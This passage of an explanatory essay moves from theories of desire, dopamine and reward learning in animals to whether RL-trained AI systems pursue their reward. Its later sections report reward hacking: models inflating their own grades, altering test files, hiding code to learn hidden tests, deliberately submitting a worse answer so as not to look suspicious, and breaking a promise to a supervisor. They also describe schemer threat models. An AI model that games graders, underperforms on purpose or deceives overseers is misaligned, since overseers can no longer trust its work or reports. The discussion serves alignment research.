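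That is a fair reply, but counting parts may be misleading. An animal that already pursued pleasure in food and warmth might need only a small change to enjoy its young as well, while a new final desire might need a larger one. We know too little about how genes build desires to say. The argument gives some support to altruism and shows that hedonism shouldn't be the default view.

Pleasure may still be important. Garson separates the usual hedonism, which concerns the content of our final desires, from what he calls reinforcement hedonism. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have final desires for anything, including other people's welfare, but these desires last only if they are associated with pleasure. The pleasure can come from imagination, so a monk may go on wanting sex all his life because he enjoys thinking about it. We drew the same distinction for the rat in the maze,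 which might value its reward or might only have tendencies that the reward strengthened.

Garson says that his view would be undermined if a single cause produced both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, because pleasure wouldn't then be doing the strengthening. Some researchers think that dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons use to influence others, is such a cause.

### Explaining desire by reward or by pleasure

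Neuroscience can also change what we mean by "desire". *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) lists three main accounts of desire: that desires lead to action, that they are essentially connected with pleasure, and that they open us to learning from rewards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first is the most widely held. On that account, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and her good feelings about tea are only side effects.

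Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defend the third account, the reward theory of desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes it as the view that an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward on receipt. If a father learns that his daughter has recovered, and his brain responds with the kind of learning signal that food produces in a hungry rat, the theory counts her recovery as something he desires. The theory reduces desiring to a role in reward learning without implying that reward is all people desire. The father wants his daughter to be well, and he may never have heard of learning signals.

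This account differs from the action-based one in the case of a trained robot. If an engineer switches off the learning process, the robot keeps docking but no longer treats the dock as a reward when it gets there. On Arpaly and Schroeder's version, it therefore has no desire to dock, although it is still disposed to do so. Pober identifies desire with the system's prediction that something will be rewarding, so the robot might still have a desire if it kept using its stored value estimates.

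Peter Carruthers gives pleasure a much larger role, but in *Human Motives* (2023) he rejects hedonism and concludes that people have several kinds of final motive, including altruism and duty. He thinks hedonism would follow if pleasure were a feeling that is good in itself, but that pleasure instead represents its object as good, much as perception represents things as red or round. Carruthers (2024) gives the example of eating a ripe strawberry, where the pleasure presents the taste as good and so makes eating more seem worthwhile.

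In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers reduces desire to a kind of representation that includes pleasure. When we consider a holiday, for example, we imagine it, and the brain's valuation networks respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how we represent the holiday. He in turn reduces pleasure to a representation of value.

The value in question is adaptive value, roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, though people don't think of it in those terms. Desires can therefore be correct or incorrect, contrary to what Smith and Hume thought. If artificial sweeteners taste good because sweetness used to indicate calories, then on this view the pleasure of a diet drink is, oddly, something like an optical illusion. But someone who learns this may reasonably keep drinking it without feeling that she has been making a mistake.

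### One number that teaches

Reinforcement learning provides an exact account of how a reward can teach. The temporal-difference error, which we met as the prediction error, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and the agent adds a fraction α of it to its old estimate for the state it has just left, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.

Suppose that a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, a reward of 1, after which the trial ends. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. At first the sound has a value of 0, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the sound's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1.

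The cheese then produces almost no error, because 1 − 1 = 0. If the sound comes at an unpredictable moment, the error at the sound is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the mouse hears the sound but gets no cheese, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond in much the same way. The neurons fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. As the animal learns, the burst moves from the reward to the cue that predicts it, and firing drops when an expected reward doesn't come. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews the evidence.

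In a stricter test, monkeys first learned that cue A predicted juice. The experimenters then presented A with a new cue, X, before the same amount of juice, and presented two new cues, B and Y, together before juice. Since A already predicted the juice, there was no prediction error when X was added, so X should have gained no value, whereas Y should have gained some. When X and Y later appeared alone, the monkeys responded more to Y. Their dopamine neurons responded strongly to Y and not at all to X.

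Other experimenters trained rats in the same way, but used light to activate the dopamine neurons when the reward followed A and X. These rats did learn to respond to X. In a different experiment, briefly silencing the neurons when an expected reward arrived made the cues less effective, as a negative error would. These results show that dopamine can cause learning rather than just accompany it.

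None of this shows that rats want dopamine or want δ to be large. An animal that tried to maximise its prediction errors would avoid learning what to expect, because the errors shrink as its predictions improve.

### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly different brain processes. They put both words in quotation marks because they use them in a narrower sense than usual. "Liking" is the immediate pleasure of a reward, which researchers judge from an animal's face and movements. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something nasty. "Wanting", or incentive salience, makes a reward or a cue for it attractive and hard to ignore.

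In 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons that supply certain forebrain areas in rats. The rats stopped eating of their own accord, but a sweet taste still produced the usual "liking" reactions. Garson reports that "liking" depends on opioid and endocannabinoid receptors, while "wanting" depends on dopamine. He adds that some patients with Parkinson's disease who take L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, compulsively want more of it even though they don't greatly enjoy it.

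This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people pursue things in proportion to the pleasure they expect. But Garson (2016) knew of no well-documented case of someone strongly wanting something they believed would bring no pleasure at all. And Carruthers thinks that desires include an automatic urge to act as well as pleasure, so he could attribute the patients' craving mainly to the urge.

### A lever that meant salt

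In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats that had never been short of sodium. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar solution, and a third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers.

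The rats began to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, then presented the levers without any solution so that the rats couldn't find out that salt now tasted good.

When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The sugar lever became no more attractive, and the rats still ignored the third one, so general excitement doesn't explain the change. After several days with normal sodium levels, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted the strong solution since.

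The formula for δ can't explain this if the rat stores one value for each cue. Suppose the lever has a value of −1 because everything that followed it was unpleasant. The rat would then keep away until it tasted salt in the new state and revised that value. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the body's current state changes the value when the cue appears. If we ignore later rewards, the lever's attraction is r + ln κ, where r is the learned value and κ represents the body's state. In the normal state κ is 1, and the attraction is −1 + 0 = −1. If the lack of sodium raises κ to 20, the attraction is about −1 + 3 = 2.

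κ can't simply amplify all rewards, because the sugar lever would then have become more attractive too. *Reward Bases*, a paper from 2024, presents a model that avoids this problem by separating types of reward. The rat can learn that a lever means salt, and its current need then determines how much salt is worth. The dopamine response to salt itself also depends on need. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that the taste of salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below baseline, but after sodium depletion it produced larger peaks than those for sugar.

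The salt result therefore counts strongly against the idea that animals pursue only what pleased them before. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they act for reward, because the reward may depend on the state of the body. A hedonist could even say that the rats expected to enjoy the salt, since more than 80% of them made "liking" reactions towards the end of the lever's appearances, before they had tasted any. The experiment separates "wanting" from the memory of past "liking". Garson cites it as separating "wanting" from "liking" itself, but the two rose together.

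The rats that Balleine and colleagues trained seem to contradict this, since they had to taste the devalued sucrose again before they stopped working for it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post, starts from this apparent conflict. Robinson and Berridge say that rats short of sodium have likewise failed to perform actions that would get them salt until they tasted it in that state. They think the lever made the difference, because it was a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. The thirsty rats that pressed more for salty water once they needed salt may also have pressed because their lever attracted them, since it was both a means to the salt and a cue for it.

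### Errors about sounds that meant nothing

More recent work casts doubt on whether dopamine signals only reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played pairs of neutral sounds to 14 rats, with A before B and C before D. Because the rats got no food with the sounds and no sound had any value yet, δ should have been 0 throughout.

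Dopamine nevertheless peaked at each sound in two parts of the striatum, a brain region involved in learning and action. All the peaks shrank with repetition, as we would expect if dopamine responded to novelty. But the peaks for the sounds the rats could predict, B and D, shrank faster and further than those for A and C.

Two smaller experiments tested whether prediction was responsible. With five other rats, Costa and colleagues suddenly reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once. With six more rats, they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again, but more slowly, even though B and D were familiar and still followed another sound. The rats had apparently learned which sound to expect.

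Costa and colleagues then paired B with food for the original 14 rats, and dopamine followed the usual pattern of reward errors. In the final test, the six rats that served as controls, with normal brain function, spent more time at the food port during A than during C, although A had never come with food. They must have combined the early lesson that A leads to B with the later one that B leads to food.

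A defender of the reward theory could say that new information is itself rewarding, so r wasn't 0. Costa and colleagues answer that responses to A and C should then have grown during training, as responses to B did when B predicted food. They also point out that animals won't work to hear sounds used in this kind of training. These are good replies, but the groups were small, and in the final test the controls' dopamine responses to A and C didn't differ, though Costa and colleagues had expected them to.

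If they are right, part of the brain's best-known reward signal also helps animals learn which events follow which, whether or not those events matter to them. A burst of dopamine alone would then be poor evidence that an animal values whatever caused it.

### The puzzle of reward

In the standard theory, the number r is both a teaching signal, which changes the agent's value estimates, and the target the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* that it is hard to find anything in people that plays both roles. A teaching signal has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, while the target has to be something people try to achieve for its own sake. He calls this the puzzle of reward and considers three solutions.

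The first, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals that respond to things like high-calorie food, sex and injury. These signals are stable and simple, which makes them useful for learning. But if people also act for the sake of these signals, they pursue science and love only as a means to more reward. This is an old objection to hedonism, and a nativist can reply, as Sober did to Butler, that love could be a means to something else even if it doesn't seem to be.

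De Font-Reaulx's other objection is about wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly without getting whatever normally causes it. If the signal were our target, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever hundreds of times an hour for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain. People can behave a little like this when they scroll through bad news for hours, but they often regard it as a problem and can stop themselves.

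A nativist could reply that people resist because they expect worse signals later. The rats' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, because they may have wanted the stimulation, or it may have strengthened the pressing without their wanting anything.

The second solution identifies reward with achieving the final goals we have acquired, such as raising happy children or proving a famous conjecture in mathematics. These goals are much more believable as targets, but they explain learning less well, because a mathematician may work for thirty years without proving the conjecture and still learn every day. De Font-Reaulx also sees a regress here. We presumably acquire new final goals by learning, but learning needs a target, which final goals were supposed to provide.

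The regress is less serious than it looks, because the signal a learning rule needs doesn't have to be anything the agent wants. In Garson's reinforcement hedonism, for example, pleasure determines which desires last, and nobody has to aim at pleasure. A defender of the goal-based view can accept this, but then has to give up the claim that achieving our goals is also the signal we learn from.

De Font-Reaulx's own solution, evidentialism, distinguishes reward signals from the target, which is basic value. Reward signals teach by providing evidence about basic value, much as signals from the eye provide evidence about how far away an object is. He also argues in his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, that the evidence is against identifying reward signals with pleasure.

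In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step, and the agent observes only a signal of that value. Under standard assumptions, ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average for each step. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1, and the signal is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 otherwise. The agent's estimate settles at 1 if it makes smaller and smaller updates. But if sugar always adds 1 to the signal, the estimate for a sugary version of the same meal settles at 2, and more meals won't correct the mistake.

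Reasoning may correct it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. He thinks the button loses its appeal in a similar way, because an agent that knows where the signal comes from can discount it as misleading evidence.

This fits the doughnut better than it fits addiction. We can go on seeing an optical illusion after someone has explained it, but we usually stop believing it. But many addicts know why a drug feels good and still want it badly. The salt experiment also requires an addition to the theory. The rats had only had bad experiences with the solution, so they must have had some other basis for expecting it to be good when they were short of sodium. An innate link between that need and the taste of salt would be enough, but the rats didn't learn that link from reward signals.

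It is also unclear what the signals are evidence of. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to be as holy as possible, and rightly says that we can explain Kurt's psychology even if holiness doesn't exist. But if nothing in the world makes Kurt's estimates true or false, nothing makes his signals correct on average, and we can't call any of them misleading. Carruthers could say that adaptive value determines which signals are correct, but he would then have to treat the pleasure of a diet drink as an error. De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open, though he suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to steer us towards what is good for us.

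Even a correct estimate of value wouldn't motivate every system that had one. De Font-Reaulx compares an option's value to its weight, which we can estimate from evidence but don't decide. But he says that estimates of value, unlike estimates of weight, govern what we do. A system to which nothing matters could estimate the basic value of docking as accurately as it estimates the distance to the dock, without acting on either estimate. The system would have to work differently for the estimate to affect its behaviour, and no reward signal can make that change just by being evidence.

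## Whether trained AI systems pursue their reward

When engineers train an AI system by reinforcement learning, a program uses each reward to adjust the system's parameters, the numbers in its policy network that determine what it does. The reward can change the system in this way without giving it any information. Reward in animals was puzzling because one signal seemed to need two roles, driving learning and being what the animal pursues. In AI systems, we can read in the code how reward drives learning, but it is much harder to find out whether a trained system also pursues the reward.

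### One step of training

Suppose that an agent takes action a in state s, and the environment returns a reward r. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, then changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a|s).

The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more probable in that state. The learning rate α controls the size of the step. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. These are called policy gradient methods.

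For example, a robot that can go left or right might have one parameter for each action, θ_L and θ_R, both starting at 0. It goes left with probability e^(θ_L) / (e^(θ_L) + e^(θ_R)), which is 0.5. It happens to go left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for θ_L and −0.5 for θ_R, so with α = 0.1 the parameters become 0.05 and −0.05. The probability of going left is now e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05), or about 0.525. If the robot goes left again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to about 0.549.

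The reward appears in the update rule but not in the policy π. The robot doesn't have to observe the reward, remember it or have any concept of it.

The robot can acquire a tendency even when both actions earn the same reward. If going right also earned 1, the changes would cancel out on average. But a robot that happened to go left the first few times would come to favour left, at least for a while, and no difference in reward would explain why.

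### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that many researchers have misunderstood what reward does. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward over completing the task when it can have only one. For example, a person who was a reward optimiser would choose the reward of eating pizza over the pizza itself.

Turner claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) won't mainly value their reward for its own sake. Turner also claims that a reward's role is to shape the network, so we shouldn't think of it as measuring how good an outcome is.

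His argument for the first claim starts from the update rule. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and move the gripper, because they helped to produce the rewarded action, but it doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, which played no part. If the robot later discovers what the button does, that knowledge gives it no reason to press the button. A robot that cares about tidying might even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would leave the rubbish on the floor and train the robot to care about the button instead.

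Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly want reproductive success. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If a robot earns rewards only at its goal, and the goal is the only red thing in the room, training favours seeking red things just as much as seeking reward.

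Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks these guarantees are irrelevant in practice because they assume that the agent explores everything. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, such an algorithm would eventually send the agent there. Real agents don't try every action, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

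In a note of September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy without using a model of the world to plan ahead. Examples are REINFORCE and the later, widely used PPO. He also expects intelligent agents to have some weaker desires for reward, as he thinks some people do.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is less secure as a prediction about future systems, because it depends on which thoughts contribute to success during training, and we can't work that out from the update rule.

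### How reward could become the target

The clearest exceptions are planners, which choose actions by predicted reward. AlphaZero, a Go and chess program from DeepMind, searches through possible moves and favours those it predicts are most likely to lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. Some language systems write several answers and keep the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to judge answers. But AlphaZero's search covers only moves in the game, not ways of tampering with its score. And a planner would pursue whatever it predicted to be rewarding, even if the prediction was wrong.

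A model-free method can also produce a network that does its own learning. Suppose only one of two levers gives a reward, and which lever does so sometimes changes. A simple network that has learned to pull the left lever will keep pulling it after a change until further training corrects it. A network with a memory, which receives its past rewards as input, can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can still do so once its parameters are fixed. So a simple training method doesn't imply that the trained network's behaviour is unaffected by reward.

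This network responds to the number in its input, which always equalled the reward in the update rule during training. If an engineer displayed false numbers, the network would presumably follow them and lose real reward. So it pursues something correlated with the reward, and we can't conclude that it pursues the reward itself.

Turner himself described a third route, in which someone thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before taking a bite, and the reward strengthens that thought along with the others. Over time, the person may come to care more about reward. In 2022 Turner expected AI systems to learn about things like rubbish long before they had any concept of reward.

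Language models usually learn in the opposite order. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about what a grader will reward may be available from the first step. If such thoughts raise the score, the update strengthens them. Turner said in the essay that he hadn't analysed this case. He later accepted the point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce systems that reliably choose reward over the task.

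### Telling the motives apart

Suppose that engineers train a coding assistant by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests, and that its programs nearly always pass. The assistant might want to write programs that work, or it might want the reward. It might want to pass tests, which usually goes along with both. Or it might have no general aim and only a bundle of learned responses to familiar kinds of problem. We would expect differences like these in new situations:

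| What drives the assistant | A test is wrong | It learns that the grader now rewards something the user doesn't want | It is sure that nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | Writes the correct program and fails the test | Follows the user | Works as before |
| Reward | Passes the test | Follows the grader | Has no reason to make an effort |
| Passing tests | Passes the test | Keeps passing tests | Passes any tests it can find |
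| Learned responses | Does what worked in similar cases | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

As in outcome devaluation, the test has to come before any further training, because that training could produce the new behaviour regardless of what drove the old one. The table is also a simplification, because one system can have several of these motives, and a system with a different goal may seek reward as a means to it.

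### The coin at the end of the level

In an early experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

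The share of coins an agent collects can be a misleading measure of whether it pursues them, because an agent that heads right will pick up some coins on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

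The experiment shows that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. It doesn't show whether the agent wanted to reach the end of the level or just had a set of responses, such as running right and jumping over holes. It also doesn't rule out a desire for reward, because everything in training indicated that rewards were at the right-hand end. A small game-playing network probably has no concept of reward, but we infer that from what we know about such networks rather than from the agent's behaviour when the coin was moved.

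More varied training solved the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and could then find coins anywhere in the level. The designers could vary the coin's position because they knew which correlation to break. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that variety may not help against a system that pursues reward itself. If such a system correctly works out what the grader rewards, it gets a high reward in every training environment, so the training process has nothing to correct.

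### Reward hacking

People often call it "reward hacking" when a system finds an unintended way to get a high reward. For example, a coding assistant may write a program that only returns the answers the tests check for. This behaviour does not by itself show that the assistant wants the reward.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) illustrates why this doesn't follow. It trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks in which the models graded their own work. When these grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially on ambiguous tasks such as writing summaries. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models inflated them less but remained somewhat overconfident. The update rule predicts this result whatever the models want. High grades earned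 high rewards, so training made high grades more likely, just as it made the robot more likely to go left.

Turner later made a similar reply to people who thought reward hacking had refuted him. He distinguishes exploiting a badly specified task from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Most known cases are of the first kind. He also points out that when Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step into altering its own reward function, the model almost never did so. He does not think the matter is settled when a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X", because this may be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AI systems talk in stories.

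Turner is right that a hack alone is weak evidence of motive. But some hacks depend on a fairly detailed picture of the grader, and those are harder to explain as learned tricks. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed chiefly motivated by how an evaluation's scorer worked. However, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to infer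 the motive from the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the training the company uses for its products. According to Højmark and colleagues, this and related work found that rewarding overt hacks made models behave worse in situations unlike those in training, apparently because the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

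They add that inoculation prompting partly prevents this. Developers change the instructions used during training so that the hack no longer conflicts with them. The hack can then earn the same reward while doing less damage to the model's other behaviour. This fits Turner's second claim rather well, because what the model learns seems to depend on how it interpreted what it was doing as well as on the reward.

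### What training selects for

If several motives lead to the same rewarded behaviour, we need a way to judge which of them training is likely to produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

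Suppose a coding assistant faces 100 tasks, five of which have faulty tests that only a wrong program can pass. An assistant that wants to write correct programs passes 95, while one that wants to pass the tests passes all 100. Training therefore favours the second motive over the one the developers intended. Three broad kinds of motive can each produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, so training favours them about equally.

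A trained AI system might want reward for its own sake, or something closely connected with it, such as continuing to influence behaviour after training. It might instead be a schemer, which wants something in the more distant future and seeks reward to keep the influence that would help it get that. Or its motivation might be a kludge, a mixture of narrower motives and habits that together happen to earn a high reward, such as passing tests in one kind of task and flattering the user in another.

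Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on how the system pursues it. Mallen and Shlegeris imagine a system motivated to get a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it edits the file, training doesn't strengthen the motive, because the update rule uses the original reward. But if it passes the tests because that is the easiest way to get a high number, training does strengthen the motive.

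To choose between the three kinds, Mallen and Shlegeris use what they call implicit priors, reasons to expect some motives more than others before considering the reward. A desire for reward is useful in every task, so a network may need fewer parameters for it than for a long list of separate motives. It also helps in unfamiliar tasks, where the list may contain nothing suitable. But a narrow rule is quicker to apply, and developers may use so few kinds of reward that a short list is enough. The distant goals that would lead to scheming also greatly outnumber the ways of wanting reward, though it is unclear how much this matters, since training doesn't pick goals at random.

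Current AI systems don't behave in the way that would earn the most reward, because they never try many of the hacks that would increase it. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text than to what would maximise reward. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an Anthropic model that seemed to care about reward hacking when it was writing code but behaved well in conversation, which looks more like a kludge than a single desire for reward.

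The model helps explain why the same training record is compatible with such different motives, but it can't identify any particular system's motive. Its definition of "motivation" is also very broad, covering anything that helps predict the system's choices, which can include even a tendency to close brackets in code. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how systems might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which may matter more than anything it includes.

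### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, carried out the most direct test so far. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals so that the models would come to believe false information about what the grader wants. They did not simply put this information in the prompt, because capable models often recognise such statements as a test.

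For each comparison, they trained two copies of the same model. One copy might learn that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy uses single marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so that the models couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

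The experiments had to set two parties against each other because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early experiment, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader instead. They attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. This result means that differences between versions of a model are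 more trustworthy than any one version's score.

They then applied the method to four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training when the grader was compared with the user, the leadership or European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

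Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned about the grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

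The documents always described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, to compare gaps between rates fairly when a rate is near 0% or 100%. On that scale, the gap in this test grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents about completing the task didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it then kept its word even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. Neither a set of fixed responses nor a model that simply wanted to finish its tasks would behave this way.

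Models trained to hack were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing tests, and they had learned to alter the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in the version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the version of Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to do that. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, stresses that a model can hack from a narrow habit without considering the reward, and can seek reward without hacking.

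These results are the best evidence that training can make a system care what its grader rewards, but they don't show that it produces reward optimisers in Turner's sense. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task is different from giving up the task for the reward. In one example that comes closer, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray piece of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and a late version of the model answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues chose that example for illustration, and Turner's definition requires a reliable preference. The tasks were also mostly short, the trend comes from a single training run, and training on false documents might have changed the models in unintended ways.

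If the trend is real, it weakens the second premise of the dilemma, because a reward that the network didn't need to value seems to have strengthened the model's concern with what gets rewarded. But the o3 run started from a model that had already learned from a great deal of human writing, rather than from a blank network, and even the early version responded to the grader a little.

Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion, but more modestly. A comment on the forum post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which found that in some coding environments the model often represented internally that it would be graded, without mentioning it. Usually this seemed to be a passive belief, though in some cases the model appeared to act on it. When the researchers suppressed these representations,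 the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. They saw no large change in seriously harmful behaviour.

Neither kind of experiment shows whether a model wants approval for its own sake. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a high reward for some harmful or useless behaviour. A system whose final goal is reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the behaviour away. A system that seeks reward only to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would expose it.

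## Whether habits and evolved tendencies can replace goals

A trained AI system might have no general aim, only a mixture of responses that earned reward in the past. Animals and people might be more like that than they seem. If evolved tendencies and habits together produced everything we do, goals would be a convenient way to summarise our behaviour but wouldn't explain any of it.

### Carrying out adaptations

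The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the best-known statement of part of this idea in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992). They argued that organisms carry out adaptations rather than aim at fitness, which is roughly success in leaving descendants. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it may keep working the same way after it stops helping. For example, a couple who use contraception act on a desire for sex that exists because it led to children, while trying not to have any.

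It is very plausible that organisms carry out evolved adaptations without aiming at fitness. If people aimed at fitness, they would compete to donate to sperm and egg banks. But this rules out only one particular goal, and a hungry rat can want food without wanting descendants. An animal carrying out an adaptation may be following a fixed rule, such as turning towards light, or using a capacity to form and pursue goals. To show that adaptations can replace goals altogether, one would have to show that they are all fixed rules.

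### The wasp and the robot

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that only follows rules. *Sphexishness and Capability* describes how a female lays her eggs. She builds a burrow, stings a cricket, which paralyses it but doesn't kill it, drags it inside, lays her eggs next to it, closes the burrow and never comes back. When the eggs hatch, the larvae have fresh food. Anyone watching could easily think she was planning for her young.

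In a famous story, a wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow and goes inside for a quick inspection. Meanwhile, an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away. The wasp comes out, drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. She supposedly repeats this without end if the experimenter keeps moving the cricket. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story popular, and people often cite it as evidence that insect behaviour is rigid.

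Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the observation to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879, and followed the later research up to 1985. He found that the results were much more mixed than the story suggests, even in Fabre's own account. One wasp repeated her inspection about forty times before Fabre gave up, but wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three inspections.

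Even forty repetitions would be weaker evidence against the wasp having a goal than they seem. Something has disturbed the cricket each time, so it might be sensible for the wasp to check the burrow again, just as someone who kept finding her front door open might keep checking the house. The repetition suggests that some wasps learn little from what has just happened, but an animal that learns poorly can still have goals.

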